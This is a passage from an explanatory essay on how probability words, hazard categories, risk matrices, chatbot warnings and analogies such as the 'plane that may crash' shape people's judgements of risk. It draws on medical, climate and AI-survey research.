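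The words also made people less willing to take the medicine than numbers did. On a six-point scale, willingness was 0.9 points lower when side effects were described as "common" and 0.4 points lower when they were described as "rare". But two British research groups ran all ten trials, mostly with imaginary prescriptions, and did not follow up the participants, so the trials are good evidence about first impressions but much weaker evidence about what patients do at home. Yang and colleagues, who searched the literature up to July 2026, found no study directly showing that better leaflets or labels had reduced medication errors or harm from drugs.

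An experiment on COVID-19 vaccines shows more clearly where the inflation comes from. In January 2022, Rosen, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events*, recruited 939 American adults who had not had all their doses. Half read that headache, fatigue and fever were "common" after vaccination, and half read the published rates of 41%, 47% and 8%. The first group estimated all three rates at between 41% and 50%, as if "common" meant a bit under half. That was about right for headache and fatigue but far too high for fever, which they put at 41.4%, compared with 15.4% in the group that read the number.

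Even where the averages agreed, estimates varied more with words than with numbers. For headache, the standard deviation was 29 points with the word and 17 with the number, so many people who were given the word were far too worried or not worried enough.

The participants also read about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The median estimate was 2% among those who read that it was "rare" and 0.001% among those who read the actual rate, about 1 in 83,000. A quarter of those who read "rare" put their risk at 15% or more.

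Exaggerated expectations of side effects may themselves cause harm. Smith, Webster and Rubin (2020) reviewed 72 studies in *A systematic review of factors associated with side-effect expectations from medical interventions* and found that verbal descriptions were associated with higher expectations of side effects than numbers were. Other research they cite links such expectations to the side effects people later report, partly through the nocebo effect, in which people attribute to a treatment symptoms that it did not physically cause. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which everyone took a placebo. With the usual negative wording, 54.5% attributed symptoms to the tablet, compared with 39.2% when the wording was positive. The trial varied the framing and did not compare words with numbers, so the idea that calling headaches "common" can cause them is plausible but relies on combining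 evidence from separate studies.

### Small chances of serious harm

A defender of probability words could argue that these trials are evidence against the European Commission's definitions, not against using words in general. If leaflets used "common" only for side effects that about half of patients get, readers would estimate their risk roughly correctly, as they did for headaches after vaccination.

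Probability words work for large chances, but there seems to be no word that people read as low enough for small ones. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in general practice in which the two lowest-rated expressions were "rarely", at 7.5%, and "almost never", at 9.9%. A surgeon who must warn of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death has no phrase that most patients will read as that low.

Official scales have few steps for small risks. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that they are typically symmetrical, with five to nine steps, which suits forecasts that may fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. The scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has one phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", for all probabilities from 0% to 1%. Most surgical risks worth mentioning are small, and many fall within that range. The scales also contradict each other. A 15% chance of a side effect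 is "very common" in a European medicine leaflet and "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

Suppose a surgeon believes that an operation has a 1% chance of leaving the patient deaf in one ear, and calls this "unlikely". The patient, like many people, takes "unlikely" to mean about 20%. If she would accept the operation only if the risk were below 5%, she will refuse it, though she would have agreed had she known the surgeon's figure.

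The same word can also lead a patient to accept more risk than he wants. Suppose another surgeon says "unlikely" and means 30%, which the IPCC's scale would allow. A patient who would accept a risk of up to 25% also takes the word to mean 20%, and agrees to an operation he would have refused. Neither patient can detect the mistake from the word, but in a consultation, unlike when reading a leaflet, they can ask how unlikely the outcome is.

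Precision matters more as the harm gets worse. Hardly anyone would choose differently because a headache had a 1% chance instead of 0.1%, but many people would if the outcome were death or paralysis. Harris and colleagues consider an objection to their own argument, that the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 might almost never change a patient's decision, so five levels of risk might be enough. But a five-level scale would still need five words that people agree on. Their participants used a median of seven different expressions for the ten probabilities, but they didn't choose the same ones. Agreement was highest for 0.5%, and even there only 28% gave the most common answer, "unlikely".

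Estimates of catastrophe from AI have the same problem, because Hubinger, the AI experts and the superforecasters could all honestly have called such a catastrophe "unlikely".

### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two expressions can stand for the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes. "There is a small chance that the operation will damage your hearing" draws attention to the damage happening, and a listener might expect the speaker to add "so think it over". "It is unlikely that the operation will damage your hearing" draws attention to the damage not happening, and "so I wouldn't worry" would follow naturally. Psychologists call the first kind of expression positive and the second negative, whether or not the event is welcome. "Hearing damage is unlikely" and "recovery is unlikely" are therefore both negative, although only the second is bad news.

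Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, point out that probability words can carry an implicit recommendation. A doctor may intend the recommendation, but one who thinks they are only reporting a fact may steer the patient without knowing it.

The largest recent test comes from climate science. The IPCC recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" for low-probability outcomes, including a large rise in sea level. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought that scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one with "a small probability", even though the two phrases meant the same. They also judged the negative statements to be less firmly based on evidence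 and associated them more strongly with extreme outcomes. Juanchich's explanation is that people use such phrases in everyday conversation to express disagreement or doubt (Euronews, 2025).

The effect remained after the researchers controlled for political orientation and belief in climate change, but it weakened when the projected values were higher than participants expected. Juanchich and colleagues recommend the positive terms, but their experiments asked what people thought of the science, so "a small chance" is not necessarily better for a patient deciding about an operation. Many patients might find it more alarming, and whether that is an improvement depends on how alarmed they ought to be.

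### Why speakers prefer words, and what listeners want

Speakers use probability words partly because they are easy. Mandel and Irwin mention a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts were in words. Speakers also worry, with some reason, that listeners will not understand figures. Okahata (2025), in *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks*, reports that about a third of American adults have limited numerical skills. Speakers also use words to protect themselves, since a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong.

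Regulators and manufacturers also tend to leave numbers out of the information they give patients. *PlainPairs* (2026), a collection of American medicine labels, pairs the text for prescribers with the text for patients. Percentages appear in 91.5% of the sections that tell doctors about adverse reactions, but in only 3.3% of the guides that pharmacies hand to patients. Patients therefore usually learn that a reaction can occur, but not how often it occurred in trials.

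Most listeners seem to want numbers, either alone or with words. Andreadis and colleagues found 12 samples of people who had been asked which they preferred, and in 10 of them a majority wanted numbers in one of these forms. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled, people who received numbers were also more satisfied with the information, by about half a point on a six-point scale. Mandel and Irwin call it a paradox that senders on average prefer words while receivers prefer numbers.

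However, the people who wanted numbers "alone or together with words" include some who also wanted words. Among 210 cancer patients in one of the 12 samples, 16% wanted only numbers, 28% only words and 38% both, while the rest had no preference. So more of these patients wanted words, with or without numbers (66%), than wanted numbers, with or without words (54%).

A better defence of words is that they avoid false precision. Someone with only a vague idea of a risk may feel that saying "10%" claims too much, and the dispute over Hubinger's figure shows that this worry is reasonable. Surgeons can rarely use this defence, because their risk estimates usually come from counting previous patients. Even for a speaker who is guessing, a vague word is a poor way to admit it, because "unlikely" may be based on 10,000 operations or on none. A speaker who says "somewhere between 1% and 10%, and I'm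 partly guessing" is just as modest and tells the listener much more.

Another reason to use words is kindness. A slight majority preferred words in two of the 12 samples, one of mothers asked about the care of newborn babies and the other of women attending check-ups for breast cancer. Frightened people may well find a percentage cold. But a word chosen to reassure can frighten them more than the figure would have, since patients take "rare" to mean something like 1 in 10. A doctor can instead introduce the number kindly, after asking whether the patient wants to hear it.

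### Putting the number beside the word

An obvious compromise is to give both the word and the number. Mandel and Irwin summarise the main experiment supporting this, which Budescu and colleagues published in 2009. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated what probabilities the authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and some saw the number inside the sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". The third group came closest to the intended meanings. Later studies found the same result, one of them with samples from 24 countries in 17 languages. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that access to a table elsewhere in the document reduced misreadings only slightly.

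Those experiments compared a word and number together with the word alone. Mandel and Irwin added a group that saw only the number. Their 1,202 participants read an intelligence forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians, in which an outcome was "likely", "likely" with a 60% to 90% chance, or had a 60% to 90% chance. Others saw "unlikely" or its range of 10% to 40%. Participants did no better with the word and range together than with the range alone. Unsurprisingly, both formats beat the word alone, because they gave participants the answer.

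With smaller risks, the word can mislead people. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which 339 people read about the side effects of paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug. Adding the official word to the number raised their estimates for every side effect, significantly for four of them. The two results are compatible because people already read "likely" as about 72%, well within the 60% to 90% beside it, but they read "common" as about 59%, which conflicts with the "up to 1 in 10 people" beside it in a leaflet.

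The order of the word and the number may also matter. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which misreadings were less of a problem when the number came before the word. That casts some doubt on advice to doctors from Ellen Peters, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, and two colleagues, whose model sentence Okahata gives as "Headache is a common side effect and occurs in 7 percent of people." This is surely better than saying only that headache is common, but given the evidence from paclitaxel, "7 out of 100 people get a headache" would probably be better still.

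Words still help listeners judge a figure once they have it. Harris and colleagues note that labels such as "fair" or "borderline" help people remember test results and use figures about hospitals. Few patients know whether 7% is high for a drug of this type, so a doctor might say "seven in 100, which is low for this kind of drug." The doctor should make clear that "low" is an evaluation, because it can easily become advice.

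### Language models as translators

People increasingly get probability words from AI systems. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug, for example, may read that serious side effects are "unlikely". Three studies from 2026 examined whether language models use such words as people do.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 models gave for 11 expressions with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people but gave most of them higher numbers. The gap was widest for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people did, so a reader told by a model that side effects are "unlikely" may infer a smaller risk than the model associates with the word. There was weak evidence that this inflation is greater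 for negative words than for positive ones.

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was 4.5 points from the original. Llama3-8B, a small open model, was off by 27.7 points, which is worse than if it had answered "50" every time.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions and checked whether these predicted when a model's answers to test questions were right. The ratings helped in most cases, but GPT-4o's words were worse than chance at predicting its errors on one set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then built a method that works out what each word means for a given model from how often the model is right when it uses that word, but people reading a chatbot's answer don't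 have this information.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models simulated predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions and other events, and had them choose one of seven phrases for each. A score of 1 meant that a model used all seven phrases and always gave stronger ones to higher probabilities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and its choices were on average within 8 percentage points of expert definitions. Only two other models scored 0.70 or more. Every model did badly at describing how uncertain the prediction was, mostly choosing "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the data. Giving the models the exact figures did not help, so the difficulty was in choosing the words.

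These models tended to overstate risks, whereas the results of Petridis and colleagues suggest that chatbots' wording will make risks sound smaller to readers than they are. The tasks differed, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested mainly small models, so it is still unclear whether chatbots' words overstate or understate risk. Both studies also provide little evidence about very small risks, for which words work worst. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used no probability below 5%. Petridis and colleagues drew whole numbers between 0 and 100 and counted an average error of 4.5 points as a good result. A model could do well on both tests and still call both a 1 in 100 risk and a 1 in 10,000 risk "very unlikely". A user who wants to know how small the risk is can ask for the figure and its source.

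## Categories and warning labels

A category can look more dependable than a word such as "unlikely" because it has a written rule. A hospital that labels some patients "high-risk" can state which test scores qualify for the label. But patients rarely see the rule and have to guess it from the category's name.

### Two ways to make a category

Some categories come from dividing a numerical scale into ranges. Suppose a clinic calls a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack "low" if it is under 10% and "high" otherwise. A patient at 10.1% then gets the same label as one at 60%, but a different label from one at 9.9%. If the clinic offers treatment from 10% upward, patients can at least learn from the label whether their doctors would treat them. The label is less useful to a patient who dreads the side effects and would accept treatment only above 20%.

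Other categories grade evidence. The best known belong to the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO). Its classes concern hazard, not risk. IARC describes that distinction as fundamental in its rules, printed in *Some Aromatic Amines and Related Compounds* (2021). In 2019 it changed the title of its series from the "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to the "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

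IARC's expert groups consider studies of people, studies of animals, and research on mechanisms (how the agent acts in the body). Evidence from people is "limited" if cancer is more common among those exposed but chance, bias or some other cause could explain the difference. An agent generally enters Group 2B if there is limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, or strong evidence of a mechanism. Group 2A generally requires two of these, at least one involving people or human cells.

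| Class | Label | Usual basis | Example | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Convincing evidence in people | Tobacco smoking, processed meat | These are equally dangerous |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of the three conditions | Red meat, talc | It will probably give me cancer |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of the three conditions | Mobile-phone fields | It gives a few users cancer |
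| 3 | Not classifiable | Too little evidence | Inhaled talc without asbestos, until 2024 | Scientists have found it safe |

An agent can change class when scientists become surer that it is dangerous, even if the danger itself hasn't changed. For example, IARC (2024) moved acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics and synthetic fibres, from Group 2B to Group 1, largely because of new studies of factory workers.

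None of IARC's classes means "no risk". In 2011 IARC still had a Group 4 for agents that were "probably not carcinogenic", but it has no such class in its current rules, where it states explicitly that Group 3 is not a finding of safety. The experts may add a sentence saying that an agent has been well studied and that there is no evidence of carcinogenic activity, but a headline writer could easily leave it out.

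### Mobile phones

IARC (2011) announced that 31 scientists had placed radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, the kind that phones emit, in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". They had found limited evidence linking wireless phones to glioma, a brain cancer, and to acoustic neuroma, a tumour on the nerve between ear and brain. The press release notes that "probably" and "possibly" have "no quantitative significance" in IARC's categories. The scientists did not estimate the size of the risk, but the release mentioned one study in which the heaviest users, who averaged 30 minutes a day over ten years, had a 40% higher risk of glioma.

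That increase is much smaller than it sounds. By the figures in the press release, about 160,000 people worldwide developed a glioma in 2008, or roughly 2 in every 100,000. If phones caused the 40% increase, and heavy users otherwise had the world's average risk, there would be about one extra glioma a year per 100,000 heavy users.

*The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018) reviews a survey in which Peter Wiedemann and colleagues tested how people understood the announcement. Most participants misunderstood both the word "possibly" and the 40%, and they greatly overestimated the potential risk. Those who already thought phones were risky also took "possibly" to mean a higher probability.

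Newspapers tried to explain Group 2B by naming other things in it. Understanding Uncertainty, a website about probability and risk, points out that a newspaper could make phones look dangerous by mentioning DDT and exhaust fumes, or harmless by mentioning coffee and talcum powder. All four were in the group at the time, so either list was accurate, but neither showed how likely a phone was to harm its user.

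People could also easily apply the announcement too widely, because it named a whole class of fields when the evidence concerned phones held to the head. *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields* (Freudenstein et al., 2023) tested this kind of misreading with 629 participants. Some read an excerpt implying that every source of such fields was possibly carcinogenic, while others also read an explanation that the assessment referred only to mobile phones. Without the explanation, the excerpt raised the perceived risk of all the sources, so one more paragraph could have prevented part of the misunderstanding.

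### Advice as a sign of danger

Christopher Wild, then IARC's director, recommended texting or using hands-free devices until more research was available. The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but a reader may infer from it that phones are harmful.

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, had already tested this reaction. They gave 246 people in Innsbruck a short text about "electrosmog", which included a statement from an international commission that existing limits protected the public adequately. For three quarters of the participants, the text also described one of three precautions: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping phone masts away from schools and hospitals, or making limits ten times stricter in some places, as Switzerland does. Participants who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not, although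 for the first precaution the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The three precautions had about the same effect, as if people took from each only that there was something to guard against. Adding a sentence about scientific uncertainty made no difference.

In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in choosing mast sites. It did not significantly change how threatened participants felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

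These samples were small and mostly made up of young people, and later work suggests that the effect is real but slight. Böhmert pooled the available experiments and found that precautionary advice raised the perceived risk of mobile phones by 0.14 standard deviations and that of masts by 0.18. In Böhmert's own experiments, the advice did not make people more anxious or lead them to report more symptoms near a fake Wi-Fi antenna. Explaining why the precautions work was meant to improve the advice, but it made readers think that going without them was riskier.

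Advice of this kind is therefore a poor way to reassure the public, but it may still be worth giving for its own sake. In one study Böhmert describes, 54% of people who received a booklet with recommendations tended to change how they used their phones over the next two weeks, compared with 35% of those whose booklet had none.

### Processed meat

In October 2015 IARC (2015) put processed meat, such as ham and sausages, in Group 1 because there was convincing evidence that it causes bowel cancer. Group 1 also contains tobacco smoking and asbestos. WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a Q&A published the same day, explained that being in the same group did not make them equally dangerous.

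IARC's experts estimated that each 50-gram portion of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about 20-fold, according to The Nutrition Source's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*. Invented starting rates make the difference easier to see. If 50 in 1,000 people who eat no processed meat get bowel cancer during their lives, about 59 in 1,000 who eat a portion every day would get it. If 10 in 1,000 non-smokers get lung cancer, about 200 in 1,000 smokers would.

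A substance in a lower class can even do more harm than one in a higher class. IARC put red meat in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", one class below processed meat, because the evidence against it is weaker. WHO cites an estimate that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide. The estimate for diets high in red meat is 50,000, if red meat does cause cancer. A shopper who replaced sausages with steak because "probably" sounds milder would be choosing the meat with weaker evidence against it, which may not be safer.

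The alarm that followed had at least two possible causes. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues blame the confusion of hazard with risk. English and Slevin (2015), in *How to interpret IARC findings on red and processed meat*, blame the 18% figure, a relative increase that means little to someone who does not know the starting risk. Both explanations are plausible, but a clearer label would have fixed only the confusion of hazard with risk.

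IARC has a good reason to classify agents without estimating each person's risk. It notes in its rules that many people may be exposed to a small hazard, and that some populations' exposure is unknown. Kurt Straif, who led the classification programme, said that processed meat poses a small risk to each person but matters for public health because so many people eat it. Governments need to know that a hazard is real when they plan research or dietary guidelines, but someone deciding whether to eat a ham sandwich also needs to know how large the risk is.

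### Combining two categories in a table

Businesses and public bodies often judge risks using a table with categories of probability along one side and categories of harm along the other. Each cell has a rating, usually with a colour. Tony Cox, a risk analyst, showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these tables can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

A table with only four cells is enough to show the problem. It cuts probability at 1% and harm at a loss of $100.

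| | Loss of $100 or less | Loss over $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability over 1% | Medium | High |
| Probability of 1% or less | Low | Medium |

A 0.9% chance of losing $10,000 falls in the bottom right cell, so it is "medium". Its expected loss is 0.009 × $10,000 = $90. A 50% chance of losing $101 falls in the top right cell, so it is "high", but its expected loss is only 0.5 × $101 = $50.50. Both losses are in the same column because both are over $100, even though one is barely over. The second risk is rated higher because its probability is far above the line between the rows. Someone who had the money to remove only one of these risks and followed the table would remove the one with the smaller expected loss.

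Adding more rows and columns makes such errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them, because every cell still covers a range. Cox calculated that typical tables can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

The errors are worst when the more probable harms are also the milder ones, as is often the case. In one of Cox's examples, probability and harm each run from 0 to 1, the table divides each at 0.5, and every risk's probability and harm add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.4 and harm 0.35 is below both cuts, so it is "low", with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with probability 0.7 and harm 0.05 is "medium", with an expected loss of only 0.035. In this example, every "low" risk has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one. Cox calls a table like this "worse than useless", since a person would do better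 by tossing a coin.

Ranking risks by their worst case instead of their expected loss is also sensible, and would give a different order. But the first table gets the order wrong by that standard too, because the worst possible loss is $10,000 in the "medium" case and $101 in the "high" one. A person who has the figures can compare them directly, but without them the table is a reasonable way to record rough judgements, as long as nobody treats the final colour as a measurement.

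Colours can also confuse people. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which red increased perceived risk, while people struggled to tell whether orange or yellow meant greater danger.

### Some risk or no risk

Valerie Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell University, gives the best reason to use categories anyway. She and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which, as mentioned earlier, holds that people decide from the gist of a risk. According to the theory, people start with the simplest distinction available, often between some risk and none. If both options involve some risk, they compare which has more, and they use exact numbers only if that doesn't separate the options either. On this view, a good category gives people the gist directly, so they don't have to work it out from a number.

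Part of the evidence for the theory is a well-known puzzle in which people choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The expected number of deaths is 400 under both, and most people choose the first. But when the same programmes are described by deaths, so that either 400 people die for certain or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do, most people choose the gamble.

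According to fuzzy-trace theory, the reversal happens because people compare the gist of the options. In the first version, they compare saving some people with saving some or none, so they prefer the certain option. In the second, they compare some deaths with some or none, so they prefer the gamble. Reyna and Brainerd tested this by deleting the outcome in which nobody is saved from the first gamble and the outcome in which nobody dies from the second. People could still work out the missing outcome from the remaining numbers, so anyone who calculated should have answered as before. But the reversal largely disappeared, as expected if people were comparing "some" with "none".

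David Mandel offered a different explanation in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014). Many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which makes the certain option better than the gamble. They read "400 will die" as "at least 400 will die", which makes it worse. The reversal disappeared when Mandel's text said "exactly". Chick, Reyna and Corbin replied in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016) that they still found the reversal among people who had understood the numbers as exact. The deletion experiments are still good evidence that people rely on more than the numbers, but it is less certain that the gist alone explains their choices.

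Reyna has argued that teenagers can talk themselves into unprotected sex by weighing a small chance of infection or pregnancy against guaranteed pleasure, whereas someone who thinks "no risk is better than some risk" does not weigh them at all. Reyna and Mills (2014) randomly assigned 734 adolescents to a standard sex education course, a version rewritten to emphasise the gist, or an unrelated course. Compared with the unrelated course, the rewritten one improved 17 of 26 outcomes and the standard one improved 12. Most of the outcomes were self-reported attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and the rewritten course changed several things at once. The trial is encouraging evidence for teaching the gist, but it does not show that a one-word label would have the same effect.

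The theory also helps explain why participants reacted in much the same way to Wiedemann and Schütz's three precautions about phones. The precautions varied greatly in strictness, but they all implied "some risk".

But the distinction between some risk and no risk can be the wrong one. A person who applied it to IARC's classifications would give up mobile phones and processed meat, whatever they lost by doing so. It works for unprotected sex because using a condom is a minor inconvenience and the harm can be grave. A category helps when the people who set it have already weighed the risk against the burden of avoiding it, as doctors do when they set a threshold for treatment. IARC does not make that comparison and leaves recommendations to governments and WHO.

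A category can also head a fuller description. Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page card for AI systems that combines a risk level from the European Union's AI Act with the system's benefits, its risks and what the developer has done about them. They had 235 people write an email supporting or opposing a proposed system, using either the card or a full report. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The researchers did not test a card without the risk level, so the advantage may come just from having a short, clear summary.

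### Disclaimers on chatbots

Many chatbots carry the notice "AI can make mistakes". It puts every answer in the same category, whether the user asked about a recipe or a drug overdose.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this generic notice with fuller warnings in a preregistered experiment on health advice. They recruited 540 American adults online and excluded 40 who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 500, 116 saw only the generic notice, while the other 384 first went through a series of cards. Each card named and briefly explained a risk, showed a chatbot conversation in which it occurred and described what was wrong with the answer.

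The cards came in four versions. Each covered either general risks of AI language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models produce errors, for example by generating text from probabilities. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations, about diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, their trust in AI for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use it.

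Average trust was 2.73 among those who saw any of the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the notice. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations (d = -0.45, 95% confidence interval -0.66 to -0.24). If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the cards would be less trusting about 62% of the time. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones (d = -0.26). Explaining the mechanism seemed to lower it a little further (d = -0.21), but the effect was not statistically significant.

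The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' comments suggest why. Many wrote that they would check important information, but they rarely said what or how. One had thought some of the chatbot's answers were fine until they read on the card what was wrong.

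The effect also depended on the task. Participants said how comfortable they would be using a chatbot compared with an ordinary web search. The cards made chatbots less attractive for medical questions (d = -0.29) and for help in living with an impairment (d = -0.30), but had no significant effect for therapeutic support, lifestyle advice or emotional companionship. Companionship was the only task for which people preferred the chatbot, whether or not they had read about the risks.

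Among participants who saw only the generic notice, those who did worst on two factual questions about language models trusted the models most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards reduced trust more among less knowledgeable participants than among more knowledgeable ones, which narrowed the gap. Confidence rose only among the more knowledgeable participants, and it fell most among people who do not enjoy analytical thinking.

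These comparisons were exploratory. Zhou and colleagues report three significant results out of ten, and that many tests would produce a false positive about half the time. The link between AI knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would survive a correction for this, but the links with trust (p = 0.033) and analytical thinking (p = 0.019) would not.

The experiment is good evidence that specific examples lower trust more than a generic notice does. It doesn't show whether they improve decisions, because the researchers measured self-reported trust and confidence just after a single session and never tested whether people could tell a good answer from a bad one. Lower confidence might even be an improvement in someone who had been too sure. And since every group saw either a notice or cards, the results cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect.

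### Legal warnings for companion chatbots

Some warnings are now required by law. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must give a clear notice that it is artificial. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI. During long conversations, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest taking a break. New York requires operators to remind users of all ages at least every three hours that they are not communicating with a human.

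These reminders correct users who may mistake the companion for a person, but they contain no information about harm. A lonely teenager may know that the companion is a program and still rely on it too much.

The California law also requires operators to warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A parent who reads this learns that there is a reason for caution, but not what the harm is, how often it happens or which minors are vulnerable. Parents can also easily take "some minors" to mean other people's children. Several of Zhou and colleagues' participants similarly said they were aware of the risks in their own use but worried about other users.

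The law also bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, which gives them something to do. Research on health warnings supports including such an instruction. A meta-analysis of 127 papers, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that frightening messages were generally effective, and more so when they also told people how to respond.

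## Comparisons and analogies

Comparisons usually convey what people would lose by avoiding a risk. A warning that a companion chatbot may not suit some minors leaves out what a teenager would lose by not using it. But someone who hears that building advanced AI is like boarding a plane that may crash already knows the consequences of missing a flight, and infers from them what would be lost by not building AI.

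### What a listener takes from a comparison

A speaker who wants to convey a 10% chance of death and nothing else could compare it to any familiar activity with that chance. But the listener will also apply the activity's other features to the new risk: what happens to someone who declines, what there is to gain by accepting, who has to agree, and how well anyone knows the odds. The table lists these features for three comparisons that writers have applied to advanced AI.

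| | Plane that may crash | Russian roulette | Risky heart surgery | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of death | 10%, in the usual version | 1 in 6, with one bullet in six chambers | High, but left open | Disputed |
| If you decline | You stay safely at the gate | You stay alive | You die of the disease, probably within months | Ordinary life and death go on, along with other dangers |
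| If it goes well | You reach your destination | You are no better off | You live many more years in better health | Disputed, but perhaps a much longer and healthier life |
| Who agrees to it | Each passenger | The player | The patient | A few companies and governments, for everyone |
| How well anyone knows the odds | Very well, for real planes | Exactly | Fairly well, from earlier patients | Poorly, since there are no past cases |

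The comparisons differ most in what a person loses by declining. A person loses very little by staying off a plane and nothing by refusing to pull a trigger, but a heart patient who refuses the operation soon dies. Someone who accepts one of these comparisons as apt has nearly decided whether to take the risk, whatever probability comes with it.

### The plane that may crash

The plane analogy reached a large audience in March 2023 through an essay in the New York Times. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They then accused technology companies of racing to "put all of humanity on that plane", which removes the choice the opening question offered.

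Aza Raskin, one of the three, asked the television host Lester Holt the same question. Holt answered "Leave me at the gate!", according to the forum post *Video Link*.

In the Boeing version that Axios published in September 2026, the danger lies in future aircraft that the company does not yet know how to make safe, so strictly speaking, the passenger can board today's plane without worry. That fits AI better, because the researchers' estimates mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet. But a reader who pictures a safety chief speaking just before takeoff will probably imagine their own flight crashing.

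Axios adds that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But a patient with a fatal cancer might well take a drug that had a 10% chance of killing them, because they would compare that risk with the risk from the cancer.

The day after the essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called the plane comparison "wildly misleading" because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and on data, while the estimates for AI are "just made-up numbers". That is too dismissive of credences, which can be informative even when they aren't based on frequencies. But he is right that the comparison misleads. If half the engineers who built a plane gave it a 10% chance of crashing, they would presumably have found a fault in it, and a listener will assume that AI researchers have found something similar.

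The essay mentions benefits, including help in defeating cancer and solving the climate crisis. Harari and colleagues set them aside with another comparison: the height of a skyscraper does not matter if its foundation collapses. This would be a good reason to ignore the benefits if the collapse were certain. But if its chance is 10%, the tower stands in the other 90% of cases, and its height matters a great deal.

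### What the researchers said

The 10% came from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17%) replied. The essay described the respondents as "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but they were selected for their conference papers, and many may have had no part in building the systems the essay was about. AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in three ways.

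| Question | Who received it | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| If machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people, how likely is an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction? | Participants generally | Median 5%; 48% said at least 10%; 25% said 0% |
| How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power? | A random subset | Median 5% |
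| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause the same? | Another random subset | Median 10% |

Harari and colleagues wrote that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of extinction, or similar disempowerment, from future AI systems. Their wording is closest to the second question, but the median answer to that question was 5%, so at least half of the people who answered it said 5% or less. Half did say 10% or more to the third question, which only a subset received. On the first question, 48% said 10% or more, but "extremely bad" could include outcomes short of extinction.

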